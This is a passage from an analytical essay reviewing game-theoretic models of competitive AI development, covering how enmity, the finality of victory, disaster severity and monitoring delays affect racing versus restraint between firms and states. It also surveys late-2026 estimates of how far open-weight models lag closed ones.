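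The models agree much more about the step from one developer to two. A single laboratory in Gan's model has no rival to beat and bears all the danger included in the model, so it chooses the same slow pace as the common rule. Polborn also finds that a lone developer is more cautious. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms that decide when to stop development for good. In equilibrium, competing firms take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. The effect of a merger that leaves two or more rivals is less certain. In Gan's main version, going from three laboratories to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, but at low enmity Polborn's model implies that each remaining firm would become more reckless.

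## Finality: whether those behind can still catch up

In the 2013 model, developers race once and the loser can never catch up. If it could, losing would be less bad for it. Suppose the winner of a two-developer race takes all the benefits for the first half of the period they both care about, and then the loser catches up and they share the benefits equally. The winner gets three quarters of the total and the loser one quarter, so enmity is (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.67. If the loser catches up after a tenth of the period, enmity is only 0.18. With μ = 0.5, the 2013 formula gives a disaster risk of 63 percent in the first case and zero in the second.

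A single number like this cannot show what competitors do while one of them is behind. For that, a model needs several periods.

### Deploy now, or wait and learn

In the deploy-or-wait model of Stafford and colleagues, two states compete for a military or political advantage, and each has one of three levels of knowledge. At the end of each period, a state may move up a level by chance. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build or a weaker one it understands better. The powerful version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, and the race then continues. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and wins without any danger, so waiting has a benefit that is absent from the 2013 model.

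Suppose, as an invented example, that one state is at the second level and the other is at the first. The laggard can make an attempt with a 25 percent chance of success and a 25 percent chance of disaster. The leader can choose a cautious version, with a 45 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of disaster, or a bold one, with a 47 percent chance of success and a 25 percent chance of disaster. Each state has an even chance of moving up a level in each period. If both deploy at once, the more powerful version gets the first chance to end the race, and a coin toss decides which goes first if they are equally powerful.

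The table gives the least dangerous equilibrium at each level of enmity, the equilibrium Stafford and colleagues study. Each risk is the chance that the race ends in disaster at any point.

| Enmity | Leader | Laggard | Risk with one state ahead | Risk if the laggard draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Waits | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | Waits | Waits | 3% | 8% |
| 0.5 | Deploys the cautious version | Waits | 7% | 8% |
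| 0.6 | Deploys the cautious version | Gambles | 25% | 8% |
| 0.65 | Deploys the bold version | Gambles | 33% | 8% |

At an enmity of 0.3, the leader waits because it will probably master the technology before the laggard catches up. If the laggard catches up, neither state wants to let the other go first, so both deploy the cautious version. The gap therefore makes the race safer. At 0.5, the leader is no longer willing to risk the laggard catching up, so it deploys at once, but the laggard still holds back.

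At 0.6 the laggard gambles, which raises its chance of winning to 23 percent, from the 7 percent it would have if it held back. The gamble also lowers the leader's chance of winning by about 34 percentage points and raises the risk of disaster by about 18. Gambling is worthwhile for a state that considers defeat more than about half as bad as disaster. At 0.65 the leader switches to the bold version, partly to finish the race before the laggard's attempt can go wrong. If the laggard drew level, it could compete with the cautious version instead, and the risk of disaster would fall to 8 percent.

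Stafford and colleagues prove that, over certain ranges of the other quantities, whether a laggard gambles depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the technology the laggard already has. A state too far behind to have a real chance of winning therefore does not gamble, however much it fears defeat.

This pattern holds under several changes to the model, including more than two competitors and disasters that harm only the state responsible. Stafford and colleagues advise against treating it as a reason for outsiders to help the laggard catch up or the leader get further ahead, since reducing enmity or persuading both states not to deploy may work better.

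The option of waiting is also why safer technology can backfire. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, the states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above about 20 percent, the states can sustain an equilibrium in which neither deploys while one is ahead. Their numbers imply that reducing the chance of disaster per attempt from 22 to 15 percent would raise the chance of disaster over the whole race from about 4 percent to 16 percent.

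### A race with earnings along the way

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state gets nothing from the technology until somebody wins, whereas AI companies earn money from each AI model they release. *To regulate or not* includes such earnings as an amount *b* that the competitors share in each of the race's *W* rounds. The first to complete the last round wins a much larger prize, *B*.

A safe developer pays a cost *c* in every round and advances one step. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and advances *s* steps per round, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds to finish, but it has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Others may also discover its unsafe work in any round, in which case it loses that round's earnings. A conditionally safe developer starts out safe and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round.

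The number of rounds determines how large the prize is compared with the earnings. In the paper's main example, the prize *B* is 10,000 and the earnings *b* are 4 per round. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so the earnings hardly matter. Over a million rounds, it is worth 0.01 per round, so the earnings are almost all that matters.

In a short race, then, only the prize matters. Take the prize per round, *B*/*W*, as the unit. Two safe developers expect 1/2 each. Two unsafe developers also share the prize, but they reach it *s* times as fast, so each expects (1 − *p*)*s*/2. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins outright and expects (1 − *p*)*s*, while its rival gets nothing. Both developers are better off if both are safe when

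*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe conduct spreads through the population only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. At any risk between them, unsafe conduct spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off. With five developers in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

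Long races have the opposite problem. The table compares the two cases for *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, assuming nobody discovers unsafe work.

| | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|
| Safe conduct pays better for everyone if the risk is above | 33% | 50% |
| Safe conduct spreads if the risk is above | 78% | 25% |

In a long race with a risk between 25 and 50 percent, safe development spreads even though unsafe development would give a higher average payoff. This happens because an unsafe developer can exploit a conditionally safe one for only a single round, after which its opponent is also unsafe for the rest of the race. In a short race this retaliation comes too late, because the head start from the first round is enough to win the prize. Detection also works only in long races, since losing one round's earnings matters little to a developer about to win 10,000.

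The thresholds depend on the paper's debatable choice to measure payoffs per round, which makes a prize that arrives a third sooner worth 50 percent more. If only the total payoff mattered, it would always be better in a short race for everyone to act safely than for everyone to rush, and safe behavior would spread whenever the risk exceeded 67 percent, regardless of the speed advantage.

In a supplement to the paper, a setback also harms a safe rival. This does not change the short-race thresholds, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has little else to lose. In a long race, fully shared harm raises the lower threshold from 25 to 50 percent, so conditionally safe developers no longer restrain haste that would be beneficial. Two unsafe developers still do not harm each other, so this version is milder than the 2013 model, in which ruin is shared.

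### Imitation instead of calculation

The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers learn from others' success rather than by working out a best reply, so they need no foresight. In a population of typically 100 developers, one developer now and then compares its payoff with another's and tends to copy whichever strategy has earned more. Very occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. A strategy is likely to take over if it would earn more than the alternative in a population split evenly between the two.

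Rational developers could reach a different result from developers who imitate each other. In the short race with *s* = 1.5, universal safety is a Nash equilibrium if the risk is above 67 percent, because two safe developers then have no reason to change. Universal haste is also an equilibrium, because a lone safe developer would win nothing. At risks from 67 to 78 percent, imitation leads to haste.

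This assumption makes the prediction more definite. It is plausible for a market in which many firms release products year after year and can see which practices succeed, but harder to apply to a handful of companies in a one-time race, where there is no earlier winner to copy. Later researchers have tested the behaviour directly by having people and language models play versions of this game.

Both models relax the one-shot race, either by letting the laggard catch up or by giving developers payoffs along the way. But in both, the first to finish keeps the prize permanently. A larger *W* makes the prize less important but does not change this.

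### The case for a lasting victory

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the argument that an AI lead would last, then criticise it. On this argument, a state that controlled artificial general intelligence could automate most work, including research, so its economy and technology would pull ahead of everyone else's. It would then turn that superiority into military power. If its AI also improved itself, each advance would bring the next one sooner. The state would end up with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate the world completely.

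They point out that the idea of a race depends on this last step. Without such an advantage, there is no finish line, and losing is much less frightening because other countries can catch up.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that no such finish line exists. The space race had a clear end, a flag on the Moon, but military AI capabilities accumulate steadily, and others eventually acquire them. In their view, a country could make a temporary lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation.

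Finality depends partly on what the winner decides to do. A lead of a few months could settle the race for good if the leader used it to disable its rivals, but they might still catch up if the leader only sold better software. Even a leader willing to use force might fail. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear weapons systems are not networked, so an AI-directed attack could not easily disrupt them.

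It is also unclear how far ahead a country would have to be to dominate a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15, but a lead of one level might not be enough. They cite work by Ding and Dafoe suggesting that military strength will still depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which factories need time to build however good the software is.

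### How knowledge spreads

The most concrete argument against finality is that rivals copy the leader. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies also train models on the outputs of a rival's model, a method called distillation. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic found three Chinese companies distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

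Sometimes rivals can catch up once they learn that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same general approach. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead can speed competitors up instead of leaving them behind.

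Developers that cannot copy the leader's technology could try to steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security, on which only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally at level two or three. A thief would still need the skill to use and improve what it stole, and enough computing power to run it.

Some technologies have not spread like this. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because they depend on expensive factories and on know-how that can't be downloaded. They consider AI different, but the difference is one of degree. They accept that much of the American lead before o1 came from chips and money, and that a durable lead might come from chip design, data centres and electricity. The more a takeoff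 depended on computing power, the less a rival without that power would gain from copying the leader's methods.

The strongest argument for a durable lead is that AI systems could improve themselves. Arbel and Tokson reply that the lead would last only if the returns were exponential, whereas technologies usually show diminishing returns and AI would run into shortages of hardware and power. They argue that rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. This is plausible if returns diminish quickly. But if two developers follow the same exponential path some months apart, the follower stays the same number of months behind while the absolute gap in capability keeps growing. Whether the follower's continued progress ever matters depends on what the leader does in the meantime.

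Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead reply that very rapid self-improvement makes it more likely that no human controls the leading system. This is a good reason to doubt that any state would win, but not to think that the outcome would be reversible. In the models, the greater chance of losing control would count as a higher risk of disaster.

They also expect states that are falling behind to consider sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres. Such attacks could stop a leader from pulling away, but this is little reassurance, because a government would be most tempted to risk them if it believed that the first arrival would decide the outcome permanently.

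Commercial leads look the least final. Arbel and Tokson observe that AI products have few network effects, the advantages a service like a telephone system gains as more people join. Many customers switch between models based on price and convenience. Companies that fear only losing sales to a rival should therefore have lower enmity than governments that fear conquest.

### What finality does to the incentive to race

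Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the stakes in a payoff table for two states. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order is meant to matter.

| | If victory is decisive | If the lead may not last |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

When victory is decisive, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. If the lead may not last, a state that races alone does no better than if neither raced, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

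Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. A state with the payoffs in the second column still never does worse by racing, and it does better if the other state races. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but a little distrust would be enough to upset it. Restraint becomes the better choice against a restrained rival only if racing alone is worth less than 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum look to verifiable, enforceable international agreements to make racing alone less attractive.

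### How large the leads are in late 2026

The leading companies are close together. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into an index of capability. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the front than it had been since February, with the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model.

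A longer record exists for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind at its release a month earlier, compared with 130 days for R1 and 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024.

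Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's average since January 2026 is four months, compared with three in its earlier estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate.

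High scores also do not guarantee usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it, but that the open-weight models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks customers pay for.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, uses the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate that open models lag by about 4.4 months. It finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. Epoch AI's two averages give no sign that the gap is closing, and Raschka's figures for individual releases vary too much to show whether it is.

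These measurements are good evidence that leads in released models have been short so far. Short leads suggest that a loser could soon catch up, which lowers enmity and makes a race less dangerous. But they also mean that competitors are close, and in the 2013 model close rivals who can see each other's capabilities take almost no precautions.

They are much weaker evidence about a takeoff. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company in a takeoff might keep its best systems private. Rivals would then have no model to distil and less to learn from, although they could still steal those systems.

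A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in capability once progress speeds up. At ten times the present pace, which Chan and colleagues consider possible after full automation, a 93-day lag would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's rate. The lag could shrink to about nine days if it mainly reflects research that followers have to do and their research speeds up equally. It would shrink much less if it mainly reflects the time needed to build data centres or obtain chips, and a follower without automated researchers of its own would keep falling further behind.

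## When fear of disaster restrains the race

A forecast of fast takeoff may make developers more afraid of both a rival's victory and the technology itself. In the 2013 model, fear of the technology always helps or does no harm, because a worse disaster lowers enmity. Three more recent models give different results. In one, the size of the disaster has no effect on the race. In another, a bad enough disaster leads rival states to pause. In the third, the same danger can lead to either racing or restraint.

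The models differ mainly in what a developer expects to happen if it holds back. If its rival will go ahead anyway and the danger will be just as great, even an enormous disaster is no reason to hold back. If holding back makes a disaster less likely, the developer has more reason to do so the worse the disaster would be.

### A disaster that cancels out

David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that can each deploy AGI at any time. The first to deploy (the leader) pays a cost *I*. With probability π its AI is safe and produces value *V*, of which a share *S* goes to the other state (the follower). Otherwise there is a disaster, which costs each state *D*. Their expected payoffs are

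leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A state prefers to lead if the first amount is larger than the second. Both contain the term (1 − π)*D*, so it drops out of the comparison, and the state leads whenever

*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

This condition does not include the cost of the disaster. The table shows why, using invented numbers: an 80 percent chance of safety, a value of 100, a deployment cost of 10 and no payoff for the follower.

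| Cost of disaster to each state | Leader expects | Follower expects | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

With these numbers, a state would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than 12.5. But if a disaster causes a loss of 1,000, the leader expects to gain only if AGI is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse disaster widens the region, which extends to about 2,500 if the loss is 10,000.

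Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not strike first can expect peace to continue, so waiting is worth about 0 instead of −200. The threshold for striking then rises with the cost of war. In Tan's AGI race, waiting gives no protection, because the rival deploys instead and its AI is just as likely to fail.

For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", an AI accident short of global catastrophe, would slow the race on its own. This is true of an accident that only changes beliefs about how bad a disaster would be. An accident that made AI seem more likely to fail would have some effect, because the condition for deployment still includes the probability of safety. If that probability fell from 80 to 10 percent, the threshold for deployment would rise from 12.5 to 100, since an AI that is likely to fail is unlikely to deliver the prize.

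### When the cancellation fails

The disaster cancels out of a state's choice between leading and following only if it is equally likely and equally costly to the state either way. Tan considers a state that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it puts the chance of safety at 80 percent for its own AI and 70 percent for the rival's, and a disaster costs 1,000. The expected loss is then 200 if the state leads and 300 if it follows, so the advantage of leading grows from 70 to 170. The state would deploy even if AGI had no economic value, to keep its rival from going first. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". It grows with the cost of the disaster, so a warning shot could speed up the race.

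The same formula can favour restraint, a case Tan does not discuss. A state that puts its own chance of safety at 70 percent and its rival's at 80 percent expects −240 from leading and −200 from following, so it lets the rival go first. The worse the disaster would be, the stronger this preference becomes. Tan may be right that such cases are rare, since the heads of several AI companies have justified their projects by claiming to be more careful than their competitors.

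Waiting can also gain time for safety research. In Tan's model the chance of safety rises with time, but the comparison between leading and following assumes that the rival would deploy at the same moment. If the rival needed another year, and the chance of safety would by then have risen from 80 to 90 percent, the loss would be 100 from following and 130 from leading. Tan accepts a version of this point, that the leader would have time to be careful if reliable inspections showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time. Near the end of the race, however, a laggard might learn from inspections that it was about to lose, and might then rush out an unsafe system.

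Tan lists as a limitation the assumption that both states lose the same amount in a disaster. This assumption seems harmless, because each state compares its own payoff from leading with its own payoff from following, and its loss cancels out even if its rival would lose more or less. The comparison does depend on whether a state loses more from a disaster it causes than from one its rival causes.

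One of Tan's remedies creates this difference by requiring the leader to post collateral before deploying and to forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that collateral of 2*D* would make the leader as cautious as a planner who counted both states' losses. Tan acknowledges that no state could post twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller amount would still help. The calculation assumes that the leader forfeits the collateral only if its AI turns out to be unsafe. Under the proposed rule, it would forfeit the collateral for any uncertified deployment, so in the example with a disaster cost of 1,000, collateral of 400 would have the same effect as a 2,000 penalty for failure.

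The other remedy is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize. In the same example, that share would have to be about 49 percent of the value. The required share approaches half as the disaster gets worse, because the leader ignores the disaster and has a reason to hurry unless the prize is split almost equally.

The most important omission from Tan's comparison is the outcome in which nobody deploys. With a disaster cost of 1,000, that outcome is worth 0 to each state, while a state that deploys alone expects −130. If both try to deploy and each has an even chance of being first, each expects −165. A state would therefore hold back if it thought there was more than a 21 percent chance that its rival would also hold back. When this outcome is included, a worse disaster makes mutual restraint easier to achieve, because the required chance falls from 54 percent at a disaster cost of 500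 to 2 percent at a cost of 10,000.

Tan excludes this possibility by assuming that the race is already underway and that the rival will keep accelerating. The conclusion that disaster cannot deter anyone depends on this assumption about the rival, which may be fair if the rival does not believe in the danger.

### Racing or pausing

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and six co-authors let both states choose once between a moratorium and racing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster. The logistic contest described earlier decides the winner, and greater uncertainty about the technology, σ, makes the result less predictable.

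A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. In a disaster, both states lose *C*, which may be greater than 1, so a state can consider disaster much worse than victory is good. If both states pause, one still eventually wins, safely. The model's moratorium is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban.

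Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes:

- **Mutual pause.** Each state does better by pausing, and neither needs to be persuaded that the other will.
- **Preemption.** Both states race, because each fears a rival's victory more than a disaster.
- **A coordination problem.** Each state prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races.
- **A racing laggard.** The leader pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it.

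Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race | Coordination problem | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* below 0.8 | *C* from 0.8 to 5.9 | *C* above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* below 0.8 | *C* from 0.8 to 2.2 | *C* above 2.2 |

A smaller winner's advantage makes both kinds of pause easier. Greater uncertainty does too, because speed is then less likely to decide the race. Uncertainty especially affects the point at which a state would pause even if its rival races. A state that pauses alone still has an 18 percent chance of winning when σ is 0.1 and a 32 percent chance when σ is 0.2. Because there is no disaster if that state wins, pausing alone can reduce the danger even if the rival does not respond, which cannot happen in Tan's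 model.

The laggard races alone only when the other state is well ahead. Suppose the lead is 0.2, somewhat more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. Both states race if *C* is below 1.4, and both pause if it is above 3.6. Between those values, only the laggard races, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The leader's pause still lowers the risk of disaster from 15 to about 6 percent.

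Roussel and colleagues argue that states' estimates of *C* have been rising, so a moratorium may be closer to their self-interest than critics think. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes for AI safety. These indicate growing concern, but they don't show whether any government considers a disaster 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Some of the concern may also reflect a belief that disaster is more likely rather than worse.

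Two of the authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Some of the polls and open letters the paper cites come from the institute. This is a reason to look closely at the parameter values the authors consider plausible, though it doesn't affect the algebra, which readers can check.

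The model also allows each state only one decision, so neither can respond to the other's choice. For example, a state that pauses cannot start racing when it sees its rival racing.

### Firms that can respond to each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that watch each other and choose any speed from 0 (a complete halt) to 1 ("racing"). Danger begins only when the leading firm passes a safety limit, which safety research raises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. The firms can stay at this limit by pacing, or moving at speed *g*.

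A firm's profits grow at a rate of α for each unit of its own progress and shrink at a rate of β for each unit of its rival's. In the simplest version of the model, a disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever the leading firm is beyond the safety limit, and ends both firms' profits.

Two comparisons determine what the firms can do in equilibrium. One is between racing together and pacing together. If both race, each firm's profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no danger. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth in exchange for a disaster rate of λ. If λ is below

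(1 − *g*)(α − β),

both firms prefer to race, and pacing cannot last.

The other comparison is for a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. Slowing from 1 to *g* reduces the growth of its profits by (1 − *g*)α. Its rival's progress is the same in either case, so β does not matter. If the firm is ahead at the safety limit, slowing down also avoids the danger for as long as it stays ahead. Racing remains the best reply to a racing rival as long as λ is no more than

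(1 − *g*)α.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Rate of disaster beyond the safety limit | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle range in which the danger is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.9. Relative to its initial profits, each firm's future is worth 0.400 if both pace from the safety limit and 0.345 if both race. If one firm has a small lead over a rival that is certain to keep racing, and it slows down until the rival catches up before racing again, its future is worth 0.340. This is slightly less than if it had raced throughout, so neither firm wants to hold back alone, even though both would gain if they held back together.

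Stronger rivalry makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the upper cutoff stays at 1. When each firm's progress takes more profit from the other, the firms gain less by racing together, so a smaller danger makes them prefer pacing. Racing remains an equilibrium over the same range as before, so the firms may still fail to slow down.

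This result seems to conflict with the finding that enmity reduces safety because that finding comes from one-shot models, where a developer can gain an advantage that its rival cannot respond to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to speed up too, and the more each firm's progress harms the other, the worse that outcome is for both.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because a pacing firm gives up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. But the model assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. If racing firms moved people and computers from safety to capabilities, *g* would fall and the cutoffs would rise, which could make a race harder to stop once it had begun.

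Firms may also have gone too far past the safety limit to stop, because their AI systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and the other values from the example, including a discount rate of 3, two firms that are level would stop and wait only if safety research could catch up within about 0.12 units of time. After just 0.12 units of time spent racing, catching up would take longer than that, and they would rather keep racing than wait, even though they would have preferred to pace from the start.

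### How soon hidden work must come to light

AI companies use some models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know at once that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, a company's progress is invisible to its rival and affects neither profits nor danger.

Suppose each firm promises to pace until it sees the other racing, and then to race forever. A firm that breaks the promise can race unnoticed for the length of the lag, *L*, and gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Once its rival finds out and starts racing at the same top speed, the lead stays constant. The threat of a race deters firms from breaking the promise when the lag is short, because the lead is then too small to justify starting a race, but not when the lag is long.

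The longest lag at which pacing survives depends on the danger. With the same values as before, their equations give these results:

| Rate of disaster beyond the safety limit | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

In the middle range, pacing can last only if hidden work is discovered soon enough. Greater danger allows a longer lag before discovery, because a race is a harsher punishment when it is likely to end in disaster. Stronger rivalry also allows a longer lag. At a disaster rate of 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.5 increases the longest lag at which pacing can last from 0.20 to 0.31. Racing remains a possible equilibrium at every lag. The units of time are arbitrary, so we cannot convert these lags into months.

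In a fast takeoff, secrecy would probably be more harmful than the model implies. A company that had automated its research could use an unreleased AI system to build the next one, so its hidden lead would grow faster than it does in the model. The unreleased system might also be dangerous before its release. Both are reasons to think companies would have to reveal internal progress sooner, for instance through the outside evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

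In the one-shot models discussed earlier, knowledge of rivals' capabilities can raise the risk, because close competitors cut safety and neither can respond to what the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information deters firms from speeding up because it arrives while they can still change course. The practical effect of transparency may therefore depend on timing. News that two developers are level could be harmful just before a final sprint, but learning early enough that one of them has begun to accelerate could help prevent the sprint.

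### When faster news makes trust harder

Better monitoring does not always help, even when firms can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. In their main example, this can happen when the average delay is more than 15 units of time, even if each firm knows that the other is rational.

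The model also allows for the possibility that a rival may be irrational and never stop. Two rational firms could avoid disaster by having one stop first, in the hope that the other follows, or by both stopping at an agreed time. Faster news that a firm has stopped helps the one that stops first, because a rational rival will follow it sooner. But it also makes an agreed stop more fragile. Each firm is tempted to carry on a little longer until it has proof that the other has stopped, and waiting is less dangerous when that proof arrives sooner.

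If each firm believes there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, an agreed stop is possible when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive. If news takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Better monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement unless it sped up news enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

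In this example, faster monitoring makes matters worse only when the chance that a rival is rational is between about 7 and 12 percent. These percentages are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, so even a small chance of a rational rival justifies some risk. If the benefit of stopping were smaller, firms would need more confidence that a rival is rational, and faster monitoring might make matters worse at higher percentages too.

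### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust

Writers on AI disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust problem, also called a stag hunt. The two games differ only in the best response to a rival that holds back, which is to race in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier and to hold back too in a trust problem.

The same race can be either, depending on how bad a disaster would be. The table gives a state's expected payoffs in Roussel and colleagues' model when two equally capable states compete, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

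| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The state races alone | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| The state pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

At *C* = 1 the states face a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone is better than a mutual pause. At *C* = 4 they face a trust problem. At *C* = 10 each does better by pausing even if the other races. Two analysts who disagree only about the value of *C* could therefore disagree about which game the states are playing.

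Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states face the trust problem. States have a reason to race to superintelligence only if it would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful would also be unusually dangerous if it escaped control, and a rival might start a war to stop it from being completed. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0.

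They are probably right that a more decisive technology is also more dangerous. But they go too far in saying that any non-negligible chance of war, lost control or political upheaval would make both states prefer that neither developed it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a 15 percent chance of disaster leaves the states in a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust problem in the last of their payoff tables, by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on the grounds that deterrence and cooperation both reduce the dangers. The higher value is a reasonable assumption, but their analysis does not derive it.

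A forum essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simple formula for the boundary. Let victory be worth *W*, a disaster cost *D* and no AI at all be worth 0 (this *W* is the whole value of winning, not Roussel and colleagues' winner's advantage). If *p* is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, racing alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. Restraint is the better reply to a restrained rival if this is negative, which means that

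*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If disaster is as bad as victory is good, the chance of losing control has to exceed 50 percent. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. The formula leaves out how bad it is to lose to a rival, because a state whose rival holds back is in no danger of losing. A commenter objected that victory might be as good as disaster is bad, for example to a leader who expects superintelligent AI to defeat ageing. For such a leader, the race could remain a prisoner's dilemma even at a fairly high risk.

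In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more conditional conclusion than the title suggests. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. One of them always develops AGI, so cooperation means developing it more carefully. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived downside of accelerating, both tend to accelerate. If the downside is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

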